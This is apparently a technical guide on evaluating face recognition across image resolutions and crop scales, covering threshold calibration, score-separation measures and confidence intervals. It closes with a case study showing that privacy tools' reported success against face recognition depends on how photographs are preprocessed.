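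Several of these sets remain in use. Dilaver and Riggan tested on TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace in 2026, Liu and colleagues used BRIAR in 2025, and Kim, Su and colleagues used IJB-S in 2024. Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues tested on SCface and ICB-RW in 2019. Knoche's dissertation links to a public download of XQLFW. Recent use doesn't prove that a newcomer can still obtain a dataset, since researchers keep old copies. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, yet versions of it remained common for training years later. Testers should confirm access and licence terms with the distributor before designing a test around any of these sets.

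### Published sets of sizes

Testers who shrink their own photographs can use published size ranges, which makes their results easier to compare with others'. Knoche and colleagues define four ranges for the width of the reduced face in a cross-resolution pair: 5 to 10 pixels, 10 to 40, 40 to 112, and the full 5 to 112. Each whole-pixel width within a range is equally likely. They use the same ranges for all five of their test sets.

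Random sizes would normally differ between laboratories, so Knoche and colleagues published files that list the width for each test image, in the order the images appear in the dataset. If a program sorts the photographs differently, it will assign the wrong widths to faces without showing an error message.

The middle range is broad, given how quickly performance changes within it. Only 5 of its 31 widths are below 15 pixels, so a network can do well on the range as a whole and still fail at 14 pixels. Testers interested in one camera will learn more from a few fixed sizes close to the face width it produces.

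Knoche notes that non-mated pairs in LFW often show people of different sex and ethnicity, which makes them easy to tell apart. Hair and skin tone are still visible in a very small picture, so a test based on reduced LFW pairs may understate false matches between people who look alike. SLLFW, a variant that also has 6,000 pairs, would be a stricter source because its non-mated pairs show similar-looking people.

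None of these ranges covers a gallery whose own photographs differ in resolution. Qian and colleagues built such a test for person retrieval. They used bicubic interpolation to reduce whole-body pictures from 384 by 128 pixels (height by width) to 128 by 64, 64 by 32 or 32 by 16, then enlarged them again. In the mixed test, each gallery picture gets one of the four sizes at random with equal probability. The queries are written descriptions, which have no resolution, so only the gallery's resolution varies.

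A face recognition test could use the same design by giving each gallery portrait a random size and then running separate searches with sharp, medium and very small probes. This would show whether small probes tend to match strangers whose gallery pictures are equally small. With one portrait per person, the random assignment determines whose picture is smallest, so the tester should repeat the searches with several random assignments and publish each list.

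A face test should not use the same sizes. Going from 384 by 128 pixels to 128 by 64 divides the height by three but the width by only two, so the pictures lose more detail vertically than horizontally. The test should reduce both dimensions equally, as moving the camera farther away does.

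## Running the test and reading its results

In a cross-resolution test, the tester compares probe images of each size with gallery images of each size at a single threshold, and reports the false match rate and false non-match rate for each combination. The tester then varies the crop scale while keeping the number of captured pixels on the face the same.

### Filling the grid

The face sizes tested should reflect the system's intended use. A tester can measure the widths of faces in the enrolment photographs and in an ordinary week of camera images, then pick a few sizes that cover both. Suppose a street camera mostly records faces 14 to 28 pixels wide, and the gallery mostly holds sharp custody portraits but has only a video still for a few people. Sizes of 112, 28 and 14 pixels would suit both the probes and the gallery. The probes should include the largest size even if the camera never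 records faces that large, because comparing two sharp faces provides the baseline for all the other results.

Three image sizes give nine combinations of probe and gallery size. The network processes each photograph once per size, so 1,000 probes and 1,000 gallery photographs need 6,000 embeddings. Each comparison after that is a short calculation, so leaving out some combinations saves very little computation.

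Published tests often cover only some combinations of probe and gallery resolution. In their search tests, Massoli and colleagues reduced the probes but kept the gallery at full resolution, so their results don't apply to galleries with small faces. Luevano and colleagues report averages, and an operator whose camera captures 14-pixel faces can't recover the two error rates for that size from them.

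A search test also needs probes of people who are not enrolled. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* describes a design that uses the same probes for both kinds of search. It searches with each probe twice, once with other photographs of the person in the gallery and once without them. The first set of searches shows how often the system finds the right person, and the second shows how often it accepts a match for someone who is not enrolled. Each gallery in that study contained only people from the probe's own demographic group, because a wrong person who reaches rank one rarely comes from another group.

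### Setting one threshold

If the operator already has a threshold, the test should use it. Otherwise, the tester chooses a tolerable false match rate, sorts the scores of non-mated pairs, and sets the threshold at the score that only that share of the pairs reaches. Either way, the tester uses the same threshold for every image size, because operators don't set a separate one for each size.

The non-mated pairs have to go through the front end that will be deployed. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) set thresholds for four networks on 500 unaltered photographs. They prepared the photographs in two ways, by aligning them on five landmarks and cropping them, and by resizing each whole photograph to the network's input size. The table gives the cosine similarity that produced a false match rate of 1%.

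| Network | Aligned crops | Whole images |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.179 | 0.202 |
| IRSE50 | 0.271 | 0.311 |
| FaceNet | 0.467 | 0.483 |
| MobileFace | 0.288 | 0.402 |

All four networks need a higher threshold for whole images than for aligned crops. Parlayıcı and colleagues explain that whole photographs of different people share background and framing, which raises their similarity scores. The threshold increase is 0.016 for FaceNet and 0.114 for MobileFace, so a correction measured on one network won't suit another. With MobileFace, the threshold of 0.302 that earlier researchers had used accepted 0.79% of non-mated pairs on aligned crops and 5.36% on whole images.

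Calibration photographs should carry identity labels. Without them, two photographs of the same person under different file names count as a non-mated pair, which probably gets one of the highest scores. Among 124,750 pairs, a false match rate of 0.1% leaves only about 125 above the threshold, so 30 hidden mated pairs among them would push the threshold noticeably too high. The photographs in the table had no identity labels, so Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the calibration on a second collection with one photograph per labelled person. The gap between the two front ends remained.

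The people whose photographs are used to set the threshold should not appear in the rest of the test. Their demographic mix also matters, as Bhatta and colleagues found that, on sharp portraits, a single threshold gives the lowest false match rate for Caucasian men, followed by African-American men, Caucasian women and African-American women. A tester with enough photographs should therefore report false match rates by group as well as by size.

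### Reading the grid

The figures in this example are constructed. A tester sets the threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1% for pairs of sharp faces, then measures these false non-match rates:

| Probe | Gallery at 112 pixels | Gallery at 28 pixels | Gallery at 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 1% | 4% | 45% |
| 28 pixels | 4% | 2% | 25% |
| 14 pixels | 45% | 25% | 8% |

The diagonal cells, where both photographs have the same resolution, average 3.7%. The three unequal pairings (112 with 28, 112 with 14, and 28 with 14) average 24.7%, nearly seven times as much. A tester who shrank both photographs equally would report the lower figure and miss most of the failures.

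Neither average predicts what a particular operator will see. With a sharp gallery, if 80% of the probes are 28 pixels wide and 20% are 14 pixels wide, the system will reject 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 45%, or 12.2%, of mated pairs. Readers can do this calculation for their own cameras only if the report includes the whole grid.

The false non-match rate is lower for two 14-pixel faces (8%) than for a 14-pixel face and a sharp one (45%), but the false match rate could be much higher. Suppose it is 30% for two 14-pixel faces and 0.1% in all the other cells. The network then accepts 92% of mated 14-pixel pairs, but also 30% of pairs of strangers at that size. Comparing a 14-pixel photograph of someone who isn't enrolled with 100 gallery photographs of the same size would produce about 30 false matches.

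Accuracy on equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs would hide the high false match rate of 14 with 14. That pairing accepts almost a third of non-mated pairs, yet its accuracy is 81%, compared with about 77% for 112 with 14.

Raising the threshold enough to cut the false match rate for 14-pixel pairs to 0.1% would reject about 88% of mated pairs. This estimate assumes that mated and non-mated scores follow bell curves of equal width. A false non-match rate of 8% and a false match rate of 30% then put the two averages only 1.93 standard deviations apart, whereas the stricter threshold would be 3.09 standard deviations above the non-mated average. At the same 0.1% false match rate, 112 with 14 rejects 45% of mated pairs. The network therefore separates people less well when both images are 14 pixels, even though that pairing has the lower false non-match rate in the grid.

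### Changing crop scale alone

Three face sizes combined with five crop scales would give 15 versions of each photograph and 225 cells. It is more practical to vary crop scale at one or two face sizes once the first grid is complete.

To keep face resolution fixed, the tester first reduces the original photograph to the chosen face width, then cuts the crop with a scaled template. A face captured at 28 pixels wide then has the same detail in every crop, and only its enlargement changes. Parlayıcı and colleagues rendered aligned crops at scale ratios of 1.00, 1.09, 1.28 and 1.47. In the standard template, the eyes are 35.2 pixels apart. A ratio of 1.47 puts them 52 pixels apart if the face grows and 24 if it shrinks. Even the smallest of these faces would be equivalent to one 76 pixels wide, which is above the range where lost pixels start to affect scores.

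The template should keep the same centre and angle at every ratio. Parlayıcı and colleagues also took the landmarks from the unaltered photograph each time, so that differences in landmark detection could not add to the effect of scale. They cite research showing that a convolutional network's output can change when the image shifts by less than a pixel. A crop at the standard scale, sampled half a pixel to one side, is therefore a useful control. Changes in score no larger than the control's are not evidence of sensitivity to scale.

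The tester should first change the scale of the probe crop and leave the gallery crop at the standard scale, then change both equally. If errors rise only when the probe alone changes, the mismatch between the crops is the cause. If they rise just as much when both change, the network handles that scale poorly in general, and matching the gallery to the probe won't help. Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues tried wider boxes, but only with both crops changed equally.

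### Measuring the distance between mated and non-mated scores

Error rates count only the pairs whose scores cross the threshold. Four other measures use the scores themselves and can show deterioration before it causes errors, but each can miss a problem that an error rate would catch.

**D-prime** is the distance between the average mated and non-mated scores in units of their typical spread:

d′ = |μ_G − μ_I| / √( (σ_G² + σ_I²) / 2 )

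where μ_G and σ_G are the average and standard deviation of the mated scores, and μ_I and σ_I are those of the non-mated scores. With averages of 0.70 and 0 and both standard deviations at 0.10, d′ is 7.

The formula for d′ doesn't include a threshold, so two cells with the same d′ can have very different error rates. The figures below are invented and assume normally distributed scores and a fixed threshold of 0.40.

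| Pair | Mated average | Non-mated average | Both standard deviations | d′ | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sharp faces | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Two small faces | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 7 | Almost 0% | 99.9% |

The network tells people apart equally well in both rows, but at this threshold it would accept nearly every stranger whose photograph is as small as the probe.

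D-prime also has to be calculated from scores for the task being tested. For verification with ArcFace, Bhatta and colleagues measured a d-prime of 8.35 for Caucasian women and 8.40 for African-American women. In searches, where the non-mated score is the highest of thousands, Caucasian women had the higher d-prime.

**The gap between score tails** can be measured without assuming that scores follow bell curves. Bhatta and colleagues measured it by taking the score that only one in 1,000 mated scores falls below and subtracting the score that only one in 1,000 non-mated scores exceeds. If the result is positive, some threshold keeps both error rates at or below 0.1%. The table gives their search results for ArcFace with sharp probes and equal numbers of people and photographs in each group.

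| Group | d′ | Gap between tails |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 9.55 | 0.060 |
| Caucasian men | 8.43 | 0.059 |
| Caucasian women | 6.84 | 0.018 |
| African-American women | 6.82 | −0.044 |

The two groups of men differ by more than 1 in d′ but have almost the same gap. The two groups of women have almost the same d′, but one has a positive gap and the other a negative one. If the scores followed true bell curves, any d′ above 6.18 would guarantee a positive gap, so the negative gap shows that the real scores have longer tails, which contain the pairs that cause errors.

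Each group had 2,797 probes, so each end of the gap depends on about three scores. A few mislabelled or unusual photographs could change the result, and a small test can't measure this gap. A positive gap doesn't mean the operator's threshold lies inside it.

In a search, the **mated minus best non-mated score** for each probe is the right person's highest score minus the highest score of any stranger. A negative result means that a stranger ranked first. Suppose the difference is typically 0.40 for probes with sharp faces and 0.08 for probes with 28-pixel faces, and no stranger ranks first in either set. The rank-one identification rate is 100% for both sets, but the typical search with a 28-pixel face is close to failing. Bhatta and colleagues used this measure because modern matchers make too few errors on sharp MORPH portraits for error counts to separate the groups.

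The difference is undefined when the person isn't enrolled. It shrinks as the gallery grows, so it is only meaningful alongside the gallery's size. It can also be large when both scores are too low to pass the threshold.

**The paired cosine shift** follows the same pair of photographs from one condition to another. Parlayıcı and colleagues derived it to compare front ends in tests of tools that alter photographs to defeat face recognition, and it works equally well for scale. Let s_A be a pair's score in condition A, such as two standard crops, and s_B its score in condition B, such as two tighter crops. Each condition has its own threshold, τ_A or τ_B. The margin is the amount by which the score falls short of the threshold:

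m_A = τ_A − s_A  and  m_B = τ_B − s_B

Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the margin:

m_B − m_A = (τ_B − τ_A) + (s_A − s_B)

The term τ_B − τ_A comes from calibration alone. A photograph compared with an identical copy scores 1 in both conditions, so its margin changes by exactly that amount even though nothing has happened to the match. Removing it leaves

paired cosine shift = s_A − s_B

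and both thresholds have cancelled. If a pair scores 0.62 in condition A, where the threshold is 0.35, and 0.41 in condition B, where it is 0.30, the margin rises from −0.27 to −0.11. That is a change of 0.16. Subtracting the threshold difference of −0.05 gives 0.21, which is also 0.62 minus 0.41. With this order of subtraction, a positive shift means that similarity fell.

People who disagree about the threshold can therefore still agree on the shift. Using the shift also avoids a distortion in error rates, which must stay between 0% and 100%. In the following constructed example, the threshold is 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.10, and every mated score falls by 0.10.

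| Average mated score before | False non-match rate before | False non-match rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.1 points |
| 0.50 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2.1 points |

The shift is 0.10 in every row, but the increase in errors ranges from 2 to 34 percentage points. Converting a shift into an error rate therefore requires knowing the threshold and the distribution of scores. Parlayıcı and colleagues add that the same shift can matter more for one network than for another. They found that, within a network, the spread of non-mated scores changed by at most 10% between front ends, so shifts are reasonably comparable across them.

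The tester should calculate the shift separately for mated and non-mated pairs. In Knoche and colleagues' averages, shrinking both faces to a few pixels reduces the mated distance from about 0.3 to about 0.1 and the non-mated distance from about 1.0 to about 0.1. The shifts are −0.2 and −0.9, so strangers gain far more similarity than true matches do. The mated shift alone would look like an improvement. A report should also give the spread of the shifts, because an average can be close to zero when gains in some pairs cancel losses in others.

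### Applying one threshold to degraded probes

In the 2026 rank-one consensus study by Pangelinan and colleagues, the fixed threshold chosen on sharp probes failed at 14 pixels in all nine galleries. The system recognised at most 1.7% of enrolled men. It made almost no mistakes with men who were not enrolled, because hardly any probe reached the threshold.

The best threshold depended mainly on probe quality. It ranged from 0.455 to 0.519 for sharp probes, from 0.351 to 0.388 at 18 pixels, and from 0.296 to 0.333 at 14 pixels. The number of people in the gallery and the number of photographs of each had much less effect on it. More photographs per person helped somewhat at the fixed threshold, because the best of several scores counts. At 18 pixels, the share of enrolled men recognised rose from 22.8% with one photograph each to 43.7% with four.

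The study also included blurred probes. Blurring them had almost the same effect as reducing them to 18 pixels, although a blurred probe keeps its full pixel count. A system that chose its threshold by face width would therefore treat a badly blurred face as a sharp one.

The consensus rule replaces the threshold with a vote among the study's ten copies of the network. The system treats the person in the probe photograph as enrolled only if all ten copies rank the same gallery member first. The table compares this rule with the fixed threshold and with a threshold refitted for each condition, in the gallery of 12,500 people.

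| Probe | Rule | Enrolled men accepted | Unenrolled men rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Original | Consensus of ten | 100% | 93.9% |
| 18 pixels | Fixed threshold | 33.0% | 100% |
| 18 pixels | Refitted threshold | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| 18 pixels | Consensus of ten | 84.3% | 96.5% |
| 14 pixels | Fixed threshold | 0.9% | 100% |
| 14 pixels | Refitted threshold | 64.1% | 65.4% |
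| 14 pixels | Consensus of ten | 33.2% | 98.4% |

The consensus rule does worse than the fixed threshold on sharp probes, because all ten networks sometimes return the same wrong man. On degraded probes, its average of the two rates was 22.1 percentage points higher than the fixed threshold's, and it roughly equalled the refitted threshold without anyone needing to know the probe's condition. It still misses two-thirds of enrolled men at 14 pixels, so it mostly prevents false identifications rather than recovering lost matches.

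Requiring more networks to agree rejects more of the unenrolled but accepts fewer enrolled men. At 14 pixels, requiring two networks accepts 56.8% of enrolled men and rejects 75.5% of the unenrolled. Requiring four accepts 42.6% and rejects 92.7%.

Networks that differed in more than their starting weights might agree less often, on both right and wrong answers. Pangelinan and colleagues' largest gallery held about 52,000 photographs, compared with some 26 million in a NIST test. In a gallery the size of NIST's, all ten networks might more often return the same lookalike.

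### How certain the error rates are

The uncertainty in a false non-match rate is fairly simple to estimate when each person contributes one mated pair. The table gives the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice, for four cells of the constructed grid.

| Pairing | Measured rate | Interval with 100 people | Interval with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 with 112 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
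| 112 with 28 | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 14 with 14 | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 6.5% to 9.8% |
| 112 with 14 | 45% | 35.6% to 54.8% | 41.9% to 48.1% |

A hundred people are enough to show that 112 with 14 fails, but not to measure the small loss at 28 pixels.

False match rates are harder to judge because non-mated pairs share photographs. With one photograph each, 500 people form 500 × 499 / 2, or 124,750, pairs, and every photograph appears in 499 of them. If one person has a very common kind of face, or one photograph is badly blurred, many of that photograph's 499 pairs may score high together. For this reason, Parlayıcı and colleagues give their calibration's sample size as 500 images.

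Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, express the effect in a formula. For G people with equal numbers of photographs, the variance of the measured false match rate is

Var(FMR) = [ 2V + 4(G − 2)C ] / [ G(G − 1) ]

V is the variance of the result for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between the results for two pairs that share a person. If pairs were independent, C would be zero. With 500 people, C has 996 times the weight of V, so even a tiny dependence matters.

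If the measured rate is 1% and the correlation between pairs that share a person is 0.02, a modest value chosen for illustration, the variance is about 21 times what it would be for independent pairs. An analyst who treated the pairs as independent would report a range of 0.94% to 1.06%, but the correct range is about 0.75% to 1.25%. The 124,750 pairs provide only as much information as about 6,000 independent ones.

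One remedy is the bootstrap, which recalculates the error rate on many random variations of the test set and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The variations have to come from resampling people, or images if there is one per person. Resampling individual pairs would treat them as independent again. Fogliato and colleagues recommend two versions, of which the "double-or-nothing" bootstrap is the easier to describe:

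1. Give each person a weight of 0 or 2 by tossing a coin.
2. Weight each mated pair by its person's weight, and each non-mated pair by the product of its two people's weights.
3. Recalculate both error rates from the weighted pairs.
4. Repeat the process, perhaps 1,000 times.

A non-mated pair counts only when both people in it have a weight of 2. An older method, the subsets bootstrap, draws people at random but keeps each drawn person's comparisons with everyone, even those it did not draw. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this understates the variance of the false match rate. In a simulation with 50 people and five images of each, the subsets bootstrap could have led an analyst to conclude that one of two equally accurate algorithms was worse.

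Bootstrap intervals fail when errors are very rare. If a test of 100 people produces no false non-matches, every resampled set also has none, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. For rates near zero, Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval with a variance that accounts for shared people. In their simulations, it was the only one of the six methods that maintained its stated coverage throughout.

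To compare two cells of the grid, the tester should use the same people in both and resample them together. Someone whose photographs are difficult at 28 pixels is probably also difficult at 14, and this shared difficulty largely cancels in the difference. Parlayıcı and colleagues resample paired differences for this reason. Two cells can therefore differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, so the tester should check the interval for the difference.

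## A published case of privacy tools tested at the wrong face scale

Some people run their photographs through a privacy tool before posting them online. The tool alters each picture slightly so that face recognition systems no longer match it with the person. In testing, the tool succeeds when the system rejects a mated pair. Published success rates often exceed 90%. In a 2026 preprint, Parlayıcı and colleagues re-scored altered photographs after changing only the front end, and one method's measured success rate fell by more than half.

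### Front ends in thirteen published tests

They first examined thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026, mostly by reading the released code, to see how each test prepared photographs for the network. Only one test used the aligned crops that deployed systems normally use.

| Front end used in the test | Methods |
|---|---|
| Detection and aligned crop | TIP-IM |
| Detector's box, no alignment | AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect, Protego, and a method by Salar and colleagues |
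| Whole image resized | Adv-Makeup, DiffAM, Adv-Diffusion, GIFT, TCA², DiffPrivate, DiffProtect |
| Not documented | Adv-CPG |

The evidence is weaker for three of them. GIFT and TCA² come without an evaluation script, so their entries are based on other parts of the code, and Adv-CPG comes with no code. Adv-Makeup is a milder case than the other whole-image tests because its photographs came from a collection of already aligned faces.

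Ten of the thirteen methods share the same four thresholds, one for each of four networks. The values first appear in Adv-Makeup's code in 2021, and the other nine methods copied them. None of the papers explains where they came from. The calibration on unaltered photographs showed that these thresholds work fairly well on aligned crops but accept too many strangers as matches on whole images.

Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The Adv-CPG and DiffAM papers both report success rates for AMT-GAN on the same dataset at the same stated thresholds. For one network, the Adv-CPG paper reports 77.0% and the DiffAM paper reports 53.3%, and neither documents the choice that caused the difference.

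### Scoring the same files twice

For the main experiment, Parlayıcı and colleagues took altered versions of 1,000 photographs, each 256 by 256 pixels, from the FFHQ portrait collection. They scored every file twice without altering it again, once with a front end that resized the whole photograph to the network's input size and once with a front end that produced an aligned crop.

The researchers compared each altered photograph with its unaltered original, which went through the same front end. The method succeeded if the similarity was below a threshold, set separately for each network and front end to give a false match rate of 1%. They averaged the results over four networks, and each network scored only files from a tool that had no access to that network.

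The two front ends give the network faces at different scales. Resizing the whole photograph shrinks 256 pixels to 112, so each output pixel covers about 2.29 original pixels. The aligned crop shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to 112, so each output pixel covers about 1.78. The face is therefore about 1.28 times as large in the aligned crop, with the eyes about 35 pixels apart instead of 27.5.

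Lost detail is unlikely to explain a difference between them, because even the smaller face has as many pixels as it would in an aligned crop 87 pixels wide.

The table gives success rates for two methods on FFHQ and on 150 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. MI-FGSM is a standard method from 2018 that was not designed for faces. Parlayıcı and colleagues developed the other method, SSM-Attack.

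| Method | FFHQ, whole image | FFHQ, aligned crop | CelebA-HQ, whole image | CelebA-HQ, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 72.3% | 34.3% |
| SSM-Attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 97.8% | 89.3% |

On FFHQ, MI-FGSM lost 56% of its measured success and SSM-Attack lost 7%. The aligned results were nearly the same with a second face detector, at 25.2% for MI-FGSM and 84.5% for SSM-Attack.

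Comparing a photograph with its own original is artificial, because a real gallery would normally hold other pictures of the person. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 142 people from CelebA-HQ, using one to nine other photographs of each person as references. MI-FGSM's success rate still fell by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 37.5 when the reference was the original. SSM-Attack's rate fell by only 4.0 points, but its whole-image rate was 100%, which can hide part of a drop. At a looser threshold, with a false match rate of 10%, its success rate fell by 11.1 points.

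Success rates with aligned crops were also closer than those with whole images to the rates against Face++, a commercial service. On 99 photographs, MI-FGSM succeeded 72.0% of the time with whole images, 13.0% with aligned crops and 13.1% against Face++. The figures for SSM-Attack were 100%, 72.0% and 61.6%. The researchers can't inspect the network Face++ uses, so the front end may not account for the whole difference.

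### Which step caused the loss

To find the cause, the researchers changed the whole-image front end into the aligned one step by step, using 300 photographs. They first limited the alteration to the area the aligned crop keeps, about 61% of the photograph. They then switched to the aligned crop's resampling, added its rotation, and finally detected landmarks on the altered photograph instead of the original. The table gives the change in success rate at each step, in percentage points.

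| Step | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmark shift | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Resampling accounts for most of the loss in both columns, and cropping away 39% of the picture accounts for much less. The privacy tools' alterations moved the detected landmarks by about 2.6 pixels, which helped the tools because the slightly misaligned crop was harder to match.

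The sizes of the steps could change if the researchers added them in a different order. Each step also has its own threshold, so its figure includes the effect of recalibration. Resampling is the main step in the breakdown, but it changes both the size of the face and the exact positions at which the software reads the photograph.

### Separating face scale from sampling position

The researchers' sweep over four crop scales, described earlier, tested only the effect of face size. A ratio of 1.00 keeps the face at its whole-image size, and 1.28 is the usual mismatch on FFHQ. The table gives SSM-Attack's success rate on three of the four networks.

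| Network | Whole image | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 96.7% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 71.0% | 52.3% |
| IRSE50 | 87.7% | 85.3% | 82.7% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| FaceNet | 95.7% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 92.0% |

On IR152, the success rate hardly changed at the original scale and then fell steadily as the face grew, the pattern expected from a model that is sensitive to scale. FaceNet's success rate barely changed, although its similarity scores also shifted steadily with scale. A tester who used only FaceNet and reported only success rates would have missed the effect.

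MI-FGSM behaved differently on IR152. It had already lost its success at a ratio of 1.00, where the face was the same size as before, so something other than scale must have caused that loss. Larger ratios made little further difference.

The researchers identified the cause by keeping the scale and crop fixed and shifting only the points where the resizing step samples the photograph, by a quarter or half of an output pixel. Half an output pixel is about 1.14 pixels of the original, a shift that a viewer would not notice. The table gives MI-FGSM's success rate on 200 photographs.

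| Network | No shift | Quarter-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 22.5% | 5.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |

SSM-Attack lost at most 3.5 points on any network from the half-pixel shift.

Such a small shift can matter because of aliasing. Suppose an alteration makes the pixels in a row alternately 8 levels brighter and 8 levels darker. Software that samples every second pixel will produce a row that is 8 levels brighter throughout, or 8 levels darker if it starts one pixel later. An alteration that depends on such a pattern works only if the same positions are sampled in the test.

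FaceNet's smaller loss fits this explanation. FaceNet takes inputs of 160 by 160 pixels, while the other three networks take 112 by 112, so it reads different positions from them even in a whole-image test. When the researchers made FaceNet use the 112-pixel positions, MI-FGSM's loss between the two front ends rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent success against unfamiliar networks therefore came from those networks having the same input size as the ones used to develop the alteration.

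The three photograph collections provide another check because they frame faces differently. The table gives the paired cosine shift from whole images to aligned crops, averaged over three networks (excluding MobileFace, for reasons given below). A negative shift means the altered photograph looks more like the original in the aligned crop, so protection is weaker.

| Collection | Scale mismatch | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
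|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 1.28 | −0.134 | −0.063 |
| CelebA-HQ | 1.31 | −0.126 | −0.075 |
| LADN | 1.10 | −0.112 | −0.011 |

SSM-Attack's shift almost disappears on LADN, where faces are already close to the aligned size, while MI-FGSM's changes little. Only SSM-Attack's loss is therefore good evidence of sensitivity to face scale. MI-FGSM's 56% loss is much larger but comes mainly from sampling position. A tester who saw only the first comparison could easily have attributed both losses to scale.

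### Why success rates hide the size of the change

The loss in success rate also depends on how strong the alteration is. The researchers varied the largest change that MI-FGSM could make to a pixel, on a scale of 255 brightness levels, and scored each version with both front ends.

| Largest change per pixel | Success, whole image | Change with aligned crop | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
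| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 points | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 points | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 points | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

The largest drop in success rate is 8.2 times the smallest, but the largest cosine shift is only 1.34 times the smallest. As in the constructed example where all scores fall by the same amount, the drop in success rate looks large only in the middle, where many scores are close to the threshold.

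A paper that tested only the strongest setting could report a loss of 5 points and call the method robust, even though the front end changed the similarities nearly as much as it did at the setting that lost 22 points. The paired shift avoids this problem because it does not depend on either threshold.

### How the ranking changed

TIP-IM, the only method originally tested on aligned crops, moved in the opposite direction from the others. The researchers predicted this before running the test, because TIP-IM alters the aligned crop, and its alterations end up at the wrong scale and positions when the whole image is resized. The table compares TIP-IM with MI-FGSM and two related methods on 300 photographs.

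| Method | Success, whole image | Success, aligned crop | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% | +0.006 |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% | −0.029 |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% | −0.046 |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% | +0.184 |

TIP-IM is last by more than 42 points with whole images, but with aligned crops it beats MI-FGSM and comes close to TI-FGSM. The whole-image test understated TIP-IM by 25.2 points, more than the 14.9-point gap between the best and worst of the other three methods.

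TIP-IM's success rates come from its own settings, which allow smaller pixel changes than those of the other three methods. The last column uses the same maximum change and number of steps for all four, and the reversal remains. TIP-IM still does more computation per step, so the comparison isn't completely even.

DI-FGSM lost almost 11 points although its average similarity hardly changed, probably because the aligned thresholds are lower than the whole-image ones, so the same similarity was more likely to count as a match. An operator would experience that loss, but the cosine shift doesn't measure it, so a test should report both.

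### What eight front ends add

Parlayıcı and colleagues wrote their own alignment code, so a fault in it could have caused the result. To check, they scored one set of altered photographs with eight front ends, each with its own threshold. Two used only code from InsightFace, a widely used face recognition library. The networks, a ResNet-50, a MobileFaceNet and a ResNet-100, were newer and had not been used to create the alterations.

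| Front end | ResNet-50 | MobileFaceNet | ResNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 41.3% | 74.7% | 46.3% |
| Whole image, library code | 41.3% | 74.7% | 46.3% |
| Detector's box | 3.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, 112 pixels | 3.0% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Aligned, 128 pixels | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.3% |
| Aligned, 160 pixels | 3.7% | 20.3% | 6.7% |
| Aligned, 11% wider crop | 6.3% | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, library code | 3.7% | 20.0% | 5.7% |

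The library's results are almost identical to the researchers' own, so a coding fault is an unlikely explanation. The loss remained when the same experiment was run on another computer, but individual rates changed by up to 6.3 points, so small differences between the aligned rows mean little.

The researchers had expected success with the detector's box to fall between that with the whole image and that with aligned crops, because the box removes the background without standardising the face. Instead, success was about as low as with aligned crops, and on MobileFaceNet it was lower. They conclude that success depends on whether the front end standardises scale, but the box result doesn't fit that conclusion well. Sampling position may explain the result better, since every front end that crops the photograph samples it at new positions.

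Thresholds also transferred worst to the detector's box. Applying the 112-pixel aligned threshold to it raised the false match rate from 1% to between 2.6% and 8.9%, depending on the network, while the rate stayed between 0.97% and 1.11% across the aligned front ends. Four of the thirteen surveyed methods use a detector's box.

In a larger test of 1,000 photographs on the same three networks, MI-FGSM's average success fell from 40.9% to 1.9% and SSM-Attack's from 75.5% to 35.1%. According to the preprint, SSM-Attack's cosine shift was 10.7 times larger than on the four older networks. That ratio is misleading because the shift on MobileFace, one of the older networks, has the opposite sign and cancels most of the others, which brings the older average close to zero. Without MobileFace, the ratio is about 2.3.

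### Where the finding does not hold

MobileFace behaves differently from the other older networks. In five of six combinations of method and photograph collection, it scored altered photographs as less similar to the originals in the aligned crop than in the whole image, so the whole-image test understated protection. For SSM-Attack, the shift was between +0.136 and +0.244. MobileFace also produces much more similar embeddings for unrelated people from whole photographs, which limits how far an alteration can lower the score. Correcting for this removed about half of the anomaly.

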